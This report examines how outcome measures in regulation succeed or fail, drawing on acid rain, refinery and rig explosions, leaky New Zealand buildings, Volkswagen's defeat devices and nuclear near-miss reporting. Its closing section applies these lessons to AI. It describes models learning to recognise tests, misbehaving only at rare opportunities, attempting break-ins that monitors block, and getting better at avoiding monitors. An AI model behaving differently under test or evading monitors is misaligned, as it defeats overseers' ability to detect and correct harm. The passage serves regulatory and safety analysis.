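Researchers have little systematic evidence about which kind of rule works best. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of the same report, calls many of the claims anecdotal. The five cases below are well known because they succeeded or failed conspicuously, so they can show how outcome measures work and how they go wrong, but not how often either happens.

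| Case | Measure | Who measured, and when | What it missed | How long the fault lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US acid rain programme | Sulphur dioxide leaving the chimney | Monitors at power stations, continuously | Where the pollution landed | Excess emissions appear in the readings at once |
| Texas City and Deepwater Horizon | Injuries to workers | The companies, as injuries occurred | The risk of an explosion | Until the explosion |
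| New Zealand buildings | Compliance with vague standards | Regulators, who found it hard to judge | Leaks | Years |
| Volkswagen diesel cars | Nitrogen oxides in a laboratory test | Mostly the maker, before sale and in later samples | Emissions on the road | About seven years |
| US nuclear plants | Dangerous events short of an accident | The operators, as events occur | Events that staff don't notice or report | Varies with the event |

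### Sulphur dioxide at the chimney

The American acid rain programme limits the sulphur dioxide that power stations emit. Each operator needs enough tradable permits to cover its emissions, and can install cleaning equipment, burn cleaner coal or buy more permits. The regulator doesn't have to know which method is best, but it needs accurate emissions figures, which monitors in the chimneys provide continuously.

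Outcome monitoring suits sulphur dioxide well. The damage depends mainly on the total amount emitted, so the regulator can add up the readings. If the cleaning equipment breaks, the readings rise immediately. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarises a workshop of regulators and researchers. Some of them contrasted chimney emissions, which regulators can verify directly through continuous monitoring, with nuclear meltdowns, where regulators have to predict performance because the harm is a rare catastrophe.

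An overseer can also check the readings against the fuel. A tonne of coal that is 1 per cent sulphur produces about 20 kilograms of sulphur dioxide if all the sulphur burns and leaves the chimney, so a power station that burns a million tonnes a year should emit up to about 20,000 tonnes of the gas. If the station reports 2,000 tonnes but has no equipment to remove the gas, the monitor is probably wrong or someone has tampered with it.

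Even chimney readings don't measure the harm itself. They show how much gas leaves a power station, but not which lakes and forests it reaches. The Transportation Research Board similarly says that chemical releases in general are easier to measure than the risk they pose.

### Low injury rates before explosions

Injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery and on the Deepwater Horizon rig looked good before the explosions of 2005 and 2010. Injuries are real outcomes, and they happen often enough to count. But most injuries come from falls, slips and mishandled tools, and a company can prevent many of these accidents without making an explosion less likely.

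Suppose a refinery has 20 injuries a year and a 1 per cent chance of an explosion each year. The company buys better gloves and handrails, and injuries fall to ten a year. It also postpones maintenance, which raises the yearly chance of an explosion to 5 per cent. The refinery still has a 77 per cent chance of getting through the next five years without an explosion, and during that time anyone who judged it by injuries would think it had become safer.

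National statistics gave no better warning of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 workers. According to a Transportation Research Board committee, many observers had presumed that the American offshore rules were working well. Weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that new technology had made drilling significantly safer. The committee thinks the rules' weaknesses were already apparent in principle, but they had not yet shown up in the incident data.

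Counting events closer to a disaster, such as small leaks, helps but can still mislead. Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2015) report in *Regulation under Uncertainty* that small oil and gas leaks in Norwegian waters had become less frequent over the long term, and that no rig disaster had happened there since 1980. But in May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, gas entered a well in Norway's Gullfaks field in a similar way. Sabel and colleagues say only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe. The communication failures behind the Gullfaks incident closely resembled those behind a 2004 near-disaster on the Snorre A platform. The regulator knew about the Snorre A incident but had not got companies to fix the underlying problem.

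### Standards too vague to measure

New Zealand let builders choose their own materials and methods as long as the finished building performed well. The Regulatory Review reports that this approach contributed to a crisis involving up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings. Other causes, such as poor design or workmanship, may also have contributed. The Transportation Research Board says enforcement failed because the standards were so vague that regulators had difficulty ensuring performance.

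Coglianese and colleagues illustrate the problem of vague standards with rules for plants beside railway lines. One version requires a railway to keep plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, and another requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. Anyone with a tape measure can enforce the three-foot rule, but it would allow a dead tree four feet away that could catch fire. The vaguer rule covers the tree, but an inspector and the railway may disagree about whether it is dangerous.

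Water can also collect inside a wall for years before the owner sees mould, and by then builders may have used the same design in thousands of other homes. An inspector who checked only whether a new house looked dry would have passed many of those homes.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

Burning fuel in a diesel engine at high temperatures with plenty of oxygen reduces soot but produces more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Tuning the engine to use less fuel also tends to increase nitrogen oxides. According to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the amount of nitrogen oxides that cars could emit by more than 90 per cent from the 2007 model year. Volkswagen installed software, known as a defeat device, that recognised the official test and switched on pollution controls that did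 not operate in ordinary driving.

The EPA relied on more than outcomes. Before selling a car, a carmaker had to submit the results of a standard laboratory test. According to the Justice Department's plea agreement with Volkswagen, the carmaker also had to describe and justify every device that adjusted the pollution controls. This gave the EPA some outside-the-box access, but the carmaker wrote the description, so a dishonest carmaker could conceal what its software did.

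Makers also tested cars after selling them, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci reports that neither programme found a problem. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number of affected cars in the United States at about 590,000. Putting all of them through the standard procedure would not have revealed the problem, because the software would have recognised the test each time.

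The discovery came from measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit organisation, knew of reports that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted much more in real use. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars in the United States with portable measuring equipment on board. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) gives the results without naming the cars. CAFEE (2019), the university centre that ran the tests, identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

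| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, below the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, below the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly rural route |

On a separate trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, the Passat averaged 0.26 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, six times the limit and about 16 times its laboratory result. A cold engine usually emits more nitrogen oxides, and only the laboratory test included a cold start, so this difference should have made emissions lower on the road. The BMW's results suggested that a diesel car could meet the limit in most conditions.

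The Passat met the limit at a steady 120 kilometres an hour on flat highway, so it could have passed a road test restricted to such stretches. Thompson and colleagues found a large discrepancy but confined their conclusions to the three cars they had tested, leaving regulators to establish how many other cars had the same fault.

The road tests didn't show why the cars polluted so much. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015, sixteen months after the university's May 2014 report. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator, CARB, says that Volkswagen admitted the cheating after the two agencies demanded an explanation. By then, it had evaded the standard for seven years. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* adds that Volkswagen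 admitted in November 2015 that all its American 3-litre diesels since 2009 had another device.

Other researchers later examined the software itself. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues describe a program that searches engine software for known defeat devices and works out what they do. It found possible defeat devices in over 400 of about 900 software images spanning eight years. Access to the software therefore helped explain the cheating and estimate how far it had spread. But the program could only look for known devices, and the road tests had given investigators a reason to start looking.

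CAFEE says that the university's award was about $69,000 and that "serendipity played a major role". Regulators could easily have afforded similar tests, and they had reason to expect cheating. Yacobucci lists accusations about defeat devices going back to 1973, including one against Volkswagen that year. In 1998, the EPA accused the leading makers of heavy diesel engines of passing laboratory tests with engines that polluted more on the road. Coglianese and Nash recount in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the makers disputed the charge but agreed to pay $83 million. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told makers that it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices. It is harder for makers to program a car to recognise tests they can't predict.

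### Learning from events short of an accident

American nuclear power stations have too few serious accidents for a regulator to learn much from counting them. Operators therefore also have to report potentially dangerous events, from unexpected wear in equipment to interruptions in power generation. According to Sabel and colleagues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates each report and warns every operator that might face a similar hazard. Experts from other plants then review how the operators responded. Plants also have to meet demanding licensing requirements before they open, so the reports supplement checks on design.

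Counting dangerous events as well as accidents can give a regulator much more evidence. If each of 100 reactors has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the industry would average one accident a century. If one dangerous event in 1,000 leads to such an accident, the industry would have about ten dangerous events a year. A regulator could study their causes and might notice a doubling within a few years, while a change in the accident rate could take centuries to detect.

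This reasoning assumes that the events still reliably predict accidents. If operators reduce only the harmless kinds, reports will fall but the risk will stay the same. Reports will also fall if managers punish people who report mistakes. To encourage reporting, American airlines promise leniency to employees who report breaches of procedure, including many that managers and regulators would almost certainly never have seen otherwise. A committee from the airline, the regulator and the employee's union then agrees on a remedy.

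The National Academies committee recommends learning from near-miss data but is cautious about using it to set legal limits. Near misses may not correlate closely enough with catastrophes to justify a regulator penalising a company that has too many. A legal limit would also give companies a reason to report fewer.

### How far the cases apply to AI

AI developers use varied and rapidly changing technology, which puts them in the right-hand column of Coglianese and Lazer's scheme. Rules that prescribe a particular training method would soon be out of date. Whether regulators can rely on outcomes instead depends on the harm. A refund agent's total payouts can be measured, like emissions from a chimney, because the shop can record every payment and check the total against its bank account. The risk that the agent will help someone break into the shop's network is more like the risk of a refinery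 explosion, and a low complaint rate is weak evidence that this risk is small.

Volkswagen is the closest of the five cases to an AI system, since its cars ran shared software that behaved differently under test. Testing two cars was enough to expose cheating in hundreds of thousands because they shared this software and the fault appeared on most kinds of road. Testing one copy of an AI model can likewise reveal a fault in all the others, but only if the tester supplies an input that triggers it.

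Past outcomes are also less reassuring when many agents are copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 shops use refund agents, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. If the agents are unrelated, about ten will fail in the first year, and a regulator will have evidence to study. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average number of failures is the same, but the regulator has a 90 per cent chance of seeing none for ten years. When the model does eventually fail, it will fail in all 1,000 shops. Real copies receive different inputs and instructions, so they would not all fail at the same time. Still, 1,000 shops using one model provide much less evidence than they would if each used a different one.

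Frequent updates are a bigger problem for slow measures than for fast ones. A chimney monitor gives a new reading as soon as the operator changes the equipment, and a shop can compare refund totals before and after it changes models. But if a harm takes two years to appear, as damp in a wall might, and the developer replaces its model every four months, it will have released six newer versions by the time anyone notices. The record would then describe a model no longer in use, although its successors might share the fault if the developer reused the training data.

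Sulphur dioxide doesn't behave differently because a monitor is measuring it, although an operator can tamper with the monitor. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a test, whereas AI models can learn to do so without anyone intending it.

Comparing test results with results in real use can expose an AI model as it did Volkswagen, but outsiders will find it harder to do. Anyone can attach measuring equipment to a car and drive it on a public road, but an outside auditor needs a company's permission or a regulator's order to see its conversations with customers. The Volkswagens also polluted day after day, whereas a model might misbehave only when it had a rare opportunity to do serious harm.

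Near-miss reporting may transfer better to AI. Anthropic searched its records for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI disclosed one. A reporting system like the nuclear industry's would make such disclosures routine, and could include attempts that a monitor blocked before they did harm. Regulators don't yet know how many blocked attempts to expect for each serious incident, and a model update could change that ratio. If reports fell after an update, the new model might be safer, or it might be better at avoiding the monitor.
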